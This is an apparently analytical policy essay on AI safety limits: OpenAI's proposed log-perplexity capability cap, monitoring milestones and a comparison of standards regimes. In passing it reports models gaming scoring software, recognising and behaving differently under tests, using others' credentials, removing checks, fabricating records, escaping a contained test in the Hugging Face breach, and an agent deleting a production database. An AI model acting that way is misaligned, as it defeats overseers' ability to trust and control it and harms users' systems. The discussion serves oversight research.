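Illinois auditors will hold AI developers to safety policies that the developers write themselves and can weaken. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic set capability thresholds and promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. It dropped that promise in a new version in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

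The change is understandable, since a company that stops alone may just let a less careful rival take the lead. But companies have the most reason to skimp on safety when the race is close, which is when the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop.

OpenAI's thresholds haven't kept it from releasing models either. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

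A stricter approach is to limit capability itself until monitoring improves. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a rule of this kind for the whole industry.

### Pauses by one company at a time

OpenAI and Anthropic had already stopped some work after the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The table draws on *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and reports by the Associated Press. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, guided by rewards.

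| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant for deployed models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident of additional safeguards |

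These pauses show that a developer can hold something back. But both companies acted only after something had gone wrong, and each decided for itself when it had done enough to restart. By 22 November OpenAI had results for a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and for another model it was using internally.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted companies to slow down together. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he promised embedded evaluators and proposed coordination within the industry, followed by global cooperation. He called for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" (TechCrunch, quoted in The Vanguard USA, 2026). On its own, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

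Pachocki had made a similar appeal six days earlier, three days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In the opening of his essay, reproduced in the OpenAI forum thread *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, he promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but adds that broader interventions are necessary. Neither essay gave a numerical threshold for when a company should stop.

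### How log-perplexity works

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests log-perplexity as such a number. Log-perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text that it didn't see in training. Developers produce a base model through pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. Further training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent.

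For each token in the test text, the tester notes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token i given all the tokens before it. A lower score is better, and a model that assigned probability 1 to every correct token would score 0.

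Take the line of code `if paid:`, which one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) might split into three.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| `if` | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| ` paid` | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| `:` | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The logs add up to 2.41, so the log-perplexity is 2.41 / 3, or 0.80. The perplexity is e^0.80, about 2.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

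The score also depends on the base of the logarithm. Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* uses base 2, which would give these predictions a score of 1.16. OpenAI's figures probably use natural logs, because Pachocki equates log-perplexity with cross-entropy loss, which training software normally reports in natural logs. A limit would need to state the base, since 0.70 in natural logs is 1.01 in base 2.

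### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's test set is a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises the abilities that appeared as the score, L, fell. The third column below is e^(−L), which, if L uses natural logs, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

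| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in written steps |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

A rise from 37% to 47% makes a large difference over a long text because the probabilities multiply. On a typical 100-token passage, the recent model gives the correct sequence about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

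Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

OpenAI's models may reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A committee with the usual 36 months could have kept up with the old rate but not the new one.

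The new rate may not last, though. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI automating the work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, similarly says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of delayed research at once and used its spare computing power. If so, some of the drop was catching up, which OpenAI can't repeat. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes only that pretraining hasn't stopped improving, which the data support under either explanation.

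Pachocki worries that progress could accelerate again as soon as 2027, with AI producing a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining. He expects AI to help with monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with those advances.

### The proposed limit

Under the proposal, developers would agree on a capability limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The proposal's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A further limit would then apply, with its own milestone.

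To use invented numbers, a rule of this type might forbid anyone to use a base model that scores below 0.72 until monitors catch 99% of agents' attempts to escape from a test environment. Pachocki named no first limit or starting date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), so no company can comply with the proposal or break it yet.

He also wants developers to agree on how to test these models and to red-team safety cases before a model's first use, which would include internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

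A perplexity limit has some advantages over the measures that agents have outgrown. Developers can calculate the score before they turn the base model into an agent. The base model only has to predict text, so it can't search for the answer or attack the scoring software, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. The score may also help developers anticipate abilities that no one has thought to test for. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a general measure of prediction should show when to expect them.

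But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Companies would therefore have to choose the first limit largely by guesswork. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) also questions whether the lower score caused the mathematical breakthroughs. Nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time, and a handful of models from one company is too few to separate the causes.

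### Agents can improve while the score stays the same

Reasoning in written steps makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of perplexity as a metric, and Mint's *Explained* quotes the list in full. This weakness is probably the most serious one for agents.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from reasoning and other training after the base model was finished. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone, METR's time horizon grew about 60-fold. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they would have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower, and therefore better, score, but allowed nearly all of this growth in agents' capabilities.

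The chart may understate progress in those years. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that there is little test data.

A base model's score also can't reflect the harness. For example, giving an agent a saved payment card doesn't change its log-perplexity. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that the score "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a credential that gives software access to a service).

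Google DeepMind researchers have pointed out that a low score doesn't prove accuracy either, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a 40% chance and every other token less. Its first guess is always right, and it scores 0.92. Another model gives the correct token a 90% chance in eight cases out of ten, but in the other two it gives the correct token 20% and a wrong token a higher chance. Its first guess is right only 80% of the time, but its score is lower, at 0.41, because it is much more confident when it is right.

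O'Shei would instead test whether agents complete tasks, stay within their permissions and behave safely in isolated environments. These tests measure danger more directly, but they run out of hard tasks and models learn to recognise them. Developers could use perplexity to decide when to repeat them. If a new base model had clearly lower perplexity than its predecessors, the developer would have to test again for dangerous abilities and rewrite the safety case before using the model. Training that improves an agent without changing the base model would need a separate trigger, perhaps based on the time horizon.

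### Comparing scores between rivals

Companies use different tokenizers, which change the score even when the models make identical predictions. If another tokenizer treated ` paid:` as a single token, a model making the same predictions would give it a probability of 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The logs would still add up to 2.41, but dividing by two tokens instead of three raises the score from 0.80 to 1.20. A company could then appear safely above a limit of 1.0 with a model no weaker than its rival's.

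Dividing by the length of the text solves this. The line has eight characters of one byte each, so both models score 0.43 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested this unit when he supported OpenAI's decision to publish. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft had tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer, but Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the data a special case.

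Even with a common unit, a model's score depends partly on how closely the test text resembles its training data. A model trained on code like OpenAI's would do better on this test than an equally capable model trained mostly on scientific papers. The industry would need several test sets, kept secret so that nobody could train on them. It would also need someone to hold them, because OpenAI can't give its private code to every competitor and still keep it out of their training data.

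Checking the results would be harder still, because a limit would give companies a reason to make their models look worse on the benchmark. A developer could multiply every probability its model produces by 0.94 and give the remaining 6% to a token that never appears in the test. This would change a score of 0.70 to 0.76, making the model look weaker, and the developer could later remove the change without making the model any less useful. An outside tester would need access to the actual model and evidence that the developer hadn't altered it or hidden a better one. Pachocki suggests that companies check one another's safety claims, but a company might reject a sound claim to delay a competitor, or accept a weak one so that its own passes later.

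Companies can still publish their scores now. Mowshowitz argues that the trend within one company's models matters most at first, and tracking it doesn't require comparing companies. Ajeya Cotra of METR hopes others will follow OpenAI and calls perplexity a natural metric for limits. A METR colleague, writing in a personal capacity, thinks perplexity is a much better metric than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing power.

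By late November Anthropic had not published its scores. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may be one reason, since the company's stock market listing put it in a quiet period until 14 December. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, suspects the unredacted version of METR's study of Anthropic contains equivalent numbers, though he says he has no inside information.

### When monitoring is good enough

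The second half of the rule is even less precise than the first. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" sets no standard for how well the successor must work, so a company could build one that misses half of all misbehaviour and claim to have reached the milestone. A usable version would specify what the monitor has to catch, how often, and who runs the test. Even then, the results could mislead, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

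OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published 11 days after Pachocki's essay, describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study that compared six models' results on one fixed test with their behaviour in similar situations in real coding work. The test measured whether models respect warnings. The models' written reasoning included mentions of being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but only 5% to 24% of the real ones.

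Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to many models misunderstanding what the test was for. Those that worked out that they should respect warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with only 23% for those that thought they should resist a hijacking attempt. The second group presumably took the warnings for an attack. The researchers caution that the test cases match real cases only roughly and that six models is a small sample. But if a test can be wrong by as much as 37 points, a pass mark for monitoring based on it would mean very little.

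Anthropic has a similar problem. Its investigators, using tools that examine a model's internal states, found that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. For three earlier models the figure was 32% to 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

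Adversarial audits, in which AI agents with large computing budgets search for failures, seem more informative. OpenAI's audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records. However, finding failures doesn't show how many remain, and a milestone has to measure the remaining failures.

The limit might also forbid training the models needed to test whether monitoring works. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to work less well as models improve, so a monitor that catches everything a model at 0.76 does may fail on one at 0.69, and developers can't find out without training the stronger model. The limit could instead apply to use, with a few developers allowed to train slightly beyond it for tests under strict containment. That would make the rule workable, but the riskiest models would then exist before anyone knew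 how to monitor them. Containment could also fail, as it did in July, when a breach began in a test that OpenAI thought it had contained.

### Developers who don't join

As of late November, no other developer seems to have agreed to the limit. Microsoft endorsed OpenAI's transparency and called for coordination on pacing, but it did not promise to stop. Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a cap. Open-weight models are especially difficult to cap because anyone can download them, so the developer can't withdraw a model that turns out to be too capable.

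A developer's lead determines how long it can wait before companies outside the agreement catch up. Microsoft's 0.819 and OpenAI's 0.76 are about 0.06 apart, a gap Microsoft would close in about four and a half months if it improved at OpenAI's 2026 rate while OpenAI waited. The wait would be useful if OpenAI could build a better monitor in that time. If the work took two years, a company outside the agreement would pass the limit long before OpenAI was ready. Governments could extend the wait by making the limit a condition of selling AI in their markets, but that wouldn't bind a developer that sold only elsewhere.

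Competition law could block an agreement to limit capability. US and EU law generally forbid competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a good motive is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, but the US Supreme Court rejected the argument. The comparison is imperfect because the engineers were suppressing price competition, while AI developers would be holding back a product they consider dangerous. Agreeing on a common test would carry much less legal risk than agreeing on a common capability limit. A government could remove the doubt by setting the limit itself or passing an exemption.

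The US government seemed unlikely to do either. The Associated Press reported in September that Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

### The case against waiting

A user who replied to Pachocki's September essay in OpenAI's forum objected that people, not technology, cause harm, and saw no reason to slow the technology down. That fairly describes fraud or deliberate hacking with AI, but not the Hugging Face breach, which nobody ordered.

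Another objection is that companies can decide for themselves when to delay. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Individual delays work when a company finds a specific fault it can fix, but they are much less dependable when the fault is expensive to fix and a rival is close behind. Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation.

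A stronger argument against the limit is that delay withholds benefits. A model that can solve old mathematical problems may also speed up medicine or engineering, and people who would have benefited lose out while it is delayed. An agent that finds security flaws can help a hospital fix them, and if attackers use models from developers outside the agreement, a limit could weaken defenders more than attackers. OpenAI's treatment of Astra suggests a compromise in which a small group of defenders uses the restricted abilities first, but they would still be running a model that its developer can't fully monitor.

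The harm from a delay depends on its length. At the 2026 rate, a six-month wait would postpone an improvement of about 0.08, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The benefit would be large, but so would the change being released without a working monitor. An indefinite wait would be much harder to defend, and the proposal could lead to one because no one knows whether a better monitor is possible. Each limit should therefore have a review date, when an independent body would have to renew it, change the milestone or let it lapse.

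## How the cases compare

The nine cases range from a coding test that anyone could download to a European standard with legal force. The table compares what each one sets, who wrote it, how long it took, how binding it is, and what evidence there is that it works.

| Case | What it sets | Who wrote it | Time to publish and revise | Legal force | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
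| METR's time horizon | Test method and score | A nonprofit | Three task sets, about ten months apart | None | The trend survives reanalysis; scores above 16 hours are unreliable |
| SWE-bench | Coding test | Researchers, then OpenAI | Verified version lasted 18 months, its successor five | None | At least 16% of the Verified tasks were faulty |
| NIST's agent programme | Drafts, and finished advice on statistics | US agency | No finished hijacking test 22 months after the first experiments | Voluntary | Statistical method tried on questions, not agents |
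| US incident practices | Two definitions and ten management practices | NIST, NSA and CISA | 95 days after the attack, or 15 months after the White House plan | Voluntary | None yet |
| EU standards | Quality management; the rest are drafts | CEN and CENELEC | 38 months to publish the first | Presumption of conformity | None yet; the main duties start in December 2027 |
| Singapore's framework and the joint tests | Guidance for deployers; trial test methods | A Singaporean agency; government institutes | Framework revised after 118 days | Voluntary | Reports of savings; the joint tests exposed weak methods |
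| AIUC-1 and the OCC framework | Controls and product tests; a guide for bank examiners | A startup; a bank supervisor | AIUC-1 changes quarterly; the OCC has no timetable | Voluntary, backed by insurers and examiners | Little independent evidence |
| Outside audits | Yearly check against a developer's own policy | Illinois, with rules for auditors in California | Almost 18 months from signature to the first duty | Binding in Illinois | None before 2028 |
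| OpenAI's proposed limit | A stopping rule without a number | OpenAI's chief scientist | Proposal only | None | The score missed most of the gains from reasoning |

Only the EU standard and the Illinois audit have direct legal force, and neither sets a limit on how often an agent may fail. AIUC-1 comes closest to setting a pass mark. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind it, compare four AI standards and find that only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on meeting set benchmarks. But the company doesn't advertise the failure rate it accepts.

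The evidence column can mislead. METR's time horizon and SWE-bench have the most visible faults because outsiders could examine the data or the tasks. Nobody has found similar errors in the guide for bank examiners, but it contains no measurable claims that could turn out to be wrong.

### Why the timing is hard

Writers on law and technology call the gap between fast innovation and slow rule-making the "pacing problem". According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it forces policymakers to choose between acting too early, on poor information, and not acting at all. In AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws take years. The report also warns about rules that identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them, since developers can now make a model more capable by using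 more computing power when it answers. The Illinois audit duty starts at 10^26 training calculations, so a model just below that threshold could become much better through longer reasoning without crossing it.

Hurrying doesn't fully solve the problem, for a reason that the British historian of science David Collingridge gave in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people don't know enough about its effects to regulate it well. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of this point: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people do know enough, companies and users have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The Model Context Protocol ran into both problems within seven months. It was released without authorisation rules, and the later fix forced developers to rework connections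 that already worked.

Collingridge thought that societies could manage the dilemma, and the record since then supports him. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson looks at about forty years of cases and asks how much people knew about each risk and how much control they had over it. Regulators did well with new technologies when the mechanism of harm was familiar, as when a new kind of engine emits known pollutants. They also did well with some poorly understood risks, such as those of nuclear power, because a small number of competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment and could build in several layers of protection. They had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people use a technology, and with loosely defined technologies, which he says include AI.

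Parson wrote before today's agents existed and offers his types only as illustrations, but they fit the cases quite well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were new, but they got out because of two old weaknesses, too much access and too few network controls. This is probably a large part of why three agencies could write sensible advice in three months. Nobody has equally good advice about models behaving differently because they recognise a test, which is a newer mechanism.

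The cases also differ in how concentrated control is. A handful of companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could supervise them somewhat like nuclear plants. Agents in use are far more dispersed, so early rules are more practical for frontier model developers than for everyone who deploys an agent.

### Speed against broad consent

The incident practices, Singapore's framework and AIUC-1 all moved quickly, while the EU standards took years. But the fast documents also required less. The agencies and Singapore imposed no duties, and AIUC needed nobody's vote. The difference in speed therefore doesn't show that European committees waste time.

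The EU's Code of Practice is a fairer comparison, because it supports the same law and also provoked disputes over industry influence. It took under a year to write, but it carries no presumption of conformity and sets no common limit on risk.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favors developing standards quickly and cites the internet's TCP/IP protocols, which computers use to exchange data. These developed through quick, open revisions and outpaced OSI, a more rigid set of formal standards. But the paper says a fast standard earns trust only if its design is transparent, people test it repeatedly, and regulators and markets visibly adopt it. AIUC-1 is a fast standard, but one company writes it, runs the tests and issues the certificates.

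The internet comparison also makes setting standards quickly look a little better than it is. Engineers can tell within seconds whether two computers have connected, so flaws in a connection standard soon become obvious, while flaws in a safety standard may go unnoticed until an agent causes serious damage.

A workable compromise is to publish a provisional standard quickly, let people use it, and formalize it once it has a track record. ISO already allows this through its Technical Specifications. Similarly, an international network of government institutes was citing NIST's draft on benchmarks within six months.

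### Precise tests against general wording

Trout and colleagues explain why standards for agents differ so much in value by comparing them to standards for car brakes, which could set a maximum stopping distance or merely require that the car have brakes. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. AIUC-1 has a requirement specifically for them, with safeguards such as citations users can check. The ISO text can stay unchanged for years, while AIUC-1, as Trout and colleagues admit, is less stable.

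Speed limits involve this trade-off. A limit of 50 km/h takes more work to write than a ban on driving at an "unreasonable" speed, because somebody has to settle the number in advance. The vague ban takes more work to apply, because drivers and courts have to interpret it each time. *Law Proofing the Future* takes this analysis from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow and adds that precise rules become a disadvantage when the subject changes quickly. SWE-bench was a precise rule in this sense and became outdated. The guidance from Singapore and the OCC will become outdated more slowly, but two companies could do very different things and both claim to follow it.

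The conflict eases if a standard keeps its requirements in the main text and its tests in a separate annex with a faster timetable. For resistance to hijacking, the division might look like this:

| | Main text | Test annex |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Which harms count, and the highest acceptable rate of successful attacks for each | Scenarios, skill of the attackers, number of attempts, harness settings, treatment of cheating |
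| Who decides | Legislators or a full committee | A technical body |
| Revision | Every few years | Every six months, or sooner if nearly every agent passes |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) between revisions m months apart. That is a factor of 1.7 for quarterly revisions, 2.8 for half-yearly ones, 8 for yearly ones and about 33,000 for the usual five-year review. Revising every six months is realistic for hijacking, since Gray Swan's competition already runs new rounds more often than that.

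New tests can change what a pass mark means even if the standard's main text stays the same, just as METR's new tasks changed its scores for old models. The technical body should therefore run several older agents on both the old and new tests and publish the difference in scores, so that users can tell whether a higher score reflects a better agent or an easier test.

The annex is also harder to use in EU law. The Commission took about three months to cite the first standard. If every new annex needed its own citation and each took as long, an annex updated every six months would go uncited for about half that time. To avoid this, the AI Act's authorities would need a way to approve the process for updating the annex instead of each update.

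Whoever writes the annex also gains a lot of power, because they can make the whole standard stricter by choosing harder attacks. Parson accepts that adjustable controls move some authority from elected bodies to experts. Keeping the pass mark in the main text limits this shift but doesn't remove it.

### Public tests against secret ones

Models memorised some of SWE-bench's answers because both the tasks and the fixes were public. But the public code also let anyone check the examples of faulty tasks that OpenAI published. NIST's testing programme and OpenAI's perplexity measure rely on data that nobody outside has seen. This protects the scores from memorisation, but it also keeps outsiders from finding faults in the tests, so a secret test could have as many faults as SWE-bench Pro for years.

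Testers could keep tasks secret while they are in use and publish them once they are retired. A test annex that changes every six months would provide a steady supply of retired tasks. Testers could also let outside engineers inspect a random sample of the current tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The sample needn't be large. If 30% of tasks are faulty, the chance that 20 random ones are all sound is 0.7^20, or less than one in a thousand. Finding no faults in 100 tasks would support a claim that fewer than 3% are faulty, provided the inspectors can recognise faults.

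For hijacking, the testers could publish the method and keep the attacks to themselves, which would give developers nothing to memorise.

### National action against shared rules

Illinois, Singapore and the EU each acted without waiting for the rest of the world, and each has produced results. The joint tests, the ITU's work items and the proposed UN convention have wider support but bind no company. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) summarises the case of critics who fear that a strict country will handicap its own companies against foreign rivals. This worry is fair for limits on developing models but applies less to rules on selling them, because a foreign company that sells in Europe has to meet the same requirements as a European one.

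The drawbacks of acting separately grow with time, however. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* argues that nobody can add coherent standards and certification once companies have entrenched their own practices. Separate practices are already becoming entrenched for agents that buy things, with OpenAI, Google and Alipay each using their own payment or shopping protocols.

Countries could share test methods and report formats while each keeps its own pass mark. Illinois takes a similar approach in law, letting federal audit rules replace its own only if they are at least as strict. But governments first need methods that give the same result in two laboratories, and the joint tests did not settle whether such methods exist.

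### Strict requirements against cost and delay

The same critics say that standards strengthen established companies by creating barriers for new ones. Testing costs can have this effect. If a thorough hijacking test costs $100,000, a company with $1 million in yearly revenue would spend 10% of it on the test, while a company with $1 billion would spend 0.01%.

Illinois avoids this by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less. That works for audits of frontier models, which cost a great deal to train. It would work badly for companies that deploy agents, because a small company can give an agent dangerous permissions as easily as a large one. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production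 database along with its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run such commands without asking.

Singapore and the OCC base their advice on what could go wrong, which suits deployers better than a revenue threshold. Under that approach, a small company with an agent that only drafts text would have little to do. Costs would fall further if model providers ran a standard hijacking test once and shared the results with all their customers. Customers could then test only what they had added.

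Large companies don't always want strict rules. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that the organisations with the strongest interest in lax standards have the most influence over them, and that standards can slip in this way even when everyone involved acts in good faith. An established company can benefit from a rule that is expensive to follow or from one that demands very little, so the makeup of a committee matters whether its standard turns out strict or lax.

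Delay also has drawbacks, and who bears them depends on whether rules or models are delayed. The EU's postponement left job applicants without protection, while OpenAI's proposed limit would make the public, except any defenders with early access, wait for the benefits of better models.

### The case against early standards

A better argument against early standards than cost is that they can give weak methods an authority they don't deserve. A committee that writes a standard too soon can only use the methods of the day. Even if those are weak, auditors train in them, contracts refer to them, and buyers who see a certificate stop asking questions. If a committee had adopted AgentDojo's attacks as the official hijacking test in late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's certificate would have shown a success rate of 11% for the strongest attack, shortly before government testers reached 81%.

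*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* describes how such false assurance builds up. People treat good benchmark results as evidence of safety, and each time companies release a new generation of AI without a catastrophe, it becomes harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. An official certificate would presumably strengthen this habit.

Early rules can miss their target, and cloning is an example. Legislators tried to ban cloning and some stem-cell research, but according to Parson they drew the legal boundaries clumsily, and researchers' advances easily got around them. Such a law can be worse than none if it leaves people thinking that somebody has dealt with the problem. A rule for agents based on the amount of training used today, or on today's attacks, could fail in the same way.

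The usual reply is that an early standard can be provisional, lapsing on a set date unless somebody renews it. Parson argues more generally that it must be possible to tighten, loosen or change the scope of controls adopted under deep uncertainty. An expiry date forces a decision about whether to keep the standard, whereas a scheduled review can end with that decision postponed.

This could fail if the whole standard lapses, because companies that dislike it would have a reason to obstruct the renewal. It would be safer to let only the official test expire and keep the general requirement in force. Once the test expired, a company would still have to protect its agent from hijacking, but it would have to justify its own method of showing that it had done so, much as companies that don't follow a harmonised standard already must under EU law. Certificates should also expire soon after the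 test they are based on.

Renewal should depend on evidence. For a hijacking test, the body in charge could ask skilled attackers to write new attacks and compare their success rate with the rate from the official test. If the rates are close, the test can stay in use. If the gap is like the one between 11% and 81%, the test should be retired. Officials could still renew a standard out of habit, or move the date, as EU legislators did with the high-risk rules.

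Waiting also has a poor record, and electricity offers a better precedent than cloning. In 1995, Underwriters Laboratories investigated a device that cuts the power when wiring sparks, and it published a standard for the device in late 1996. The US electrical code required the device from 1999. Trout and colleagues report that residential fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 a year in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Much else about houses changed in those 23 years, so the device can't account for the whole decline, but the later rule evidently built on a prompt voluntary standard.

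Agents are harder to standardise than electrical wiring because their abilities change far faster and because they can recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result.

### What is in short supply

People tend to blame slow committees for missing standards, and sometimes they are right. Agreeing on a severity scale for control incidents or a common format for agents' logs doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that a NIST plan listed shared practices for testing AI among the matters "urgently needed and ready for standardization".

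That plan was only partly right about agents. Testers know how to record their settings, repeat their runs and report uncertainty, but the harness still makes every score harder to interpret. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) cites a case in which redesigning the interface between the agent and the computer substantially raised an unchanged model's SWE-bench score. Developers constantly release new harnesses, and no accepted method predicts how an agent tested in one will behave in another.

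Methods for monitoring agents in use have similar gaps. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems after release, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident tracking. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at a later NIST workshop on incidents warned that isolating one computer may not stop a compromised agent that can reach many connected services. A committee could require companies to contain such an agent, but it couldn't yet tell all of them how to do it. Faster ballots wouldn't close these gaps, which come from a lack of measurement and engineering knowledge.

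Staff shortages are also a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some public institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research at all. The US center and METR's team inside Anthropic are both small for the work they do. Chris Harris of the security company DTEX told IT Brew that the government lacks the resources to help private companies at the necessary scale. More money would probably help finish draft guidance sooner. It would also pay for research on measurement, though nobody can say when that research will succeed.

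Many of the worst failures had none of these causes. PocketOS's agent needed a confirmation step, which people had recommended for agents since at least 2023. Parnes writes that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were offline. He also counts about 30 incidents disclosed by four leading developers between July and October, and estimates from their reports that the true number is above 80. Better-written advice wouldn't have changed much here, because somebody still had to make companies follow the existing advice and report when they hadn't.

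Finally, some standards don't set an acceptable error rate. A bank can already test whether its payment agent makes mistakes in fewer than 1% of cases, but the EU's draft on risk management, Singapore's framework and the OCC's guide all leave the company to decide whether 1% is acceptable.
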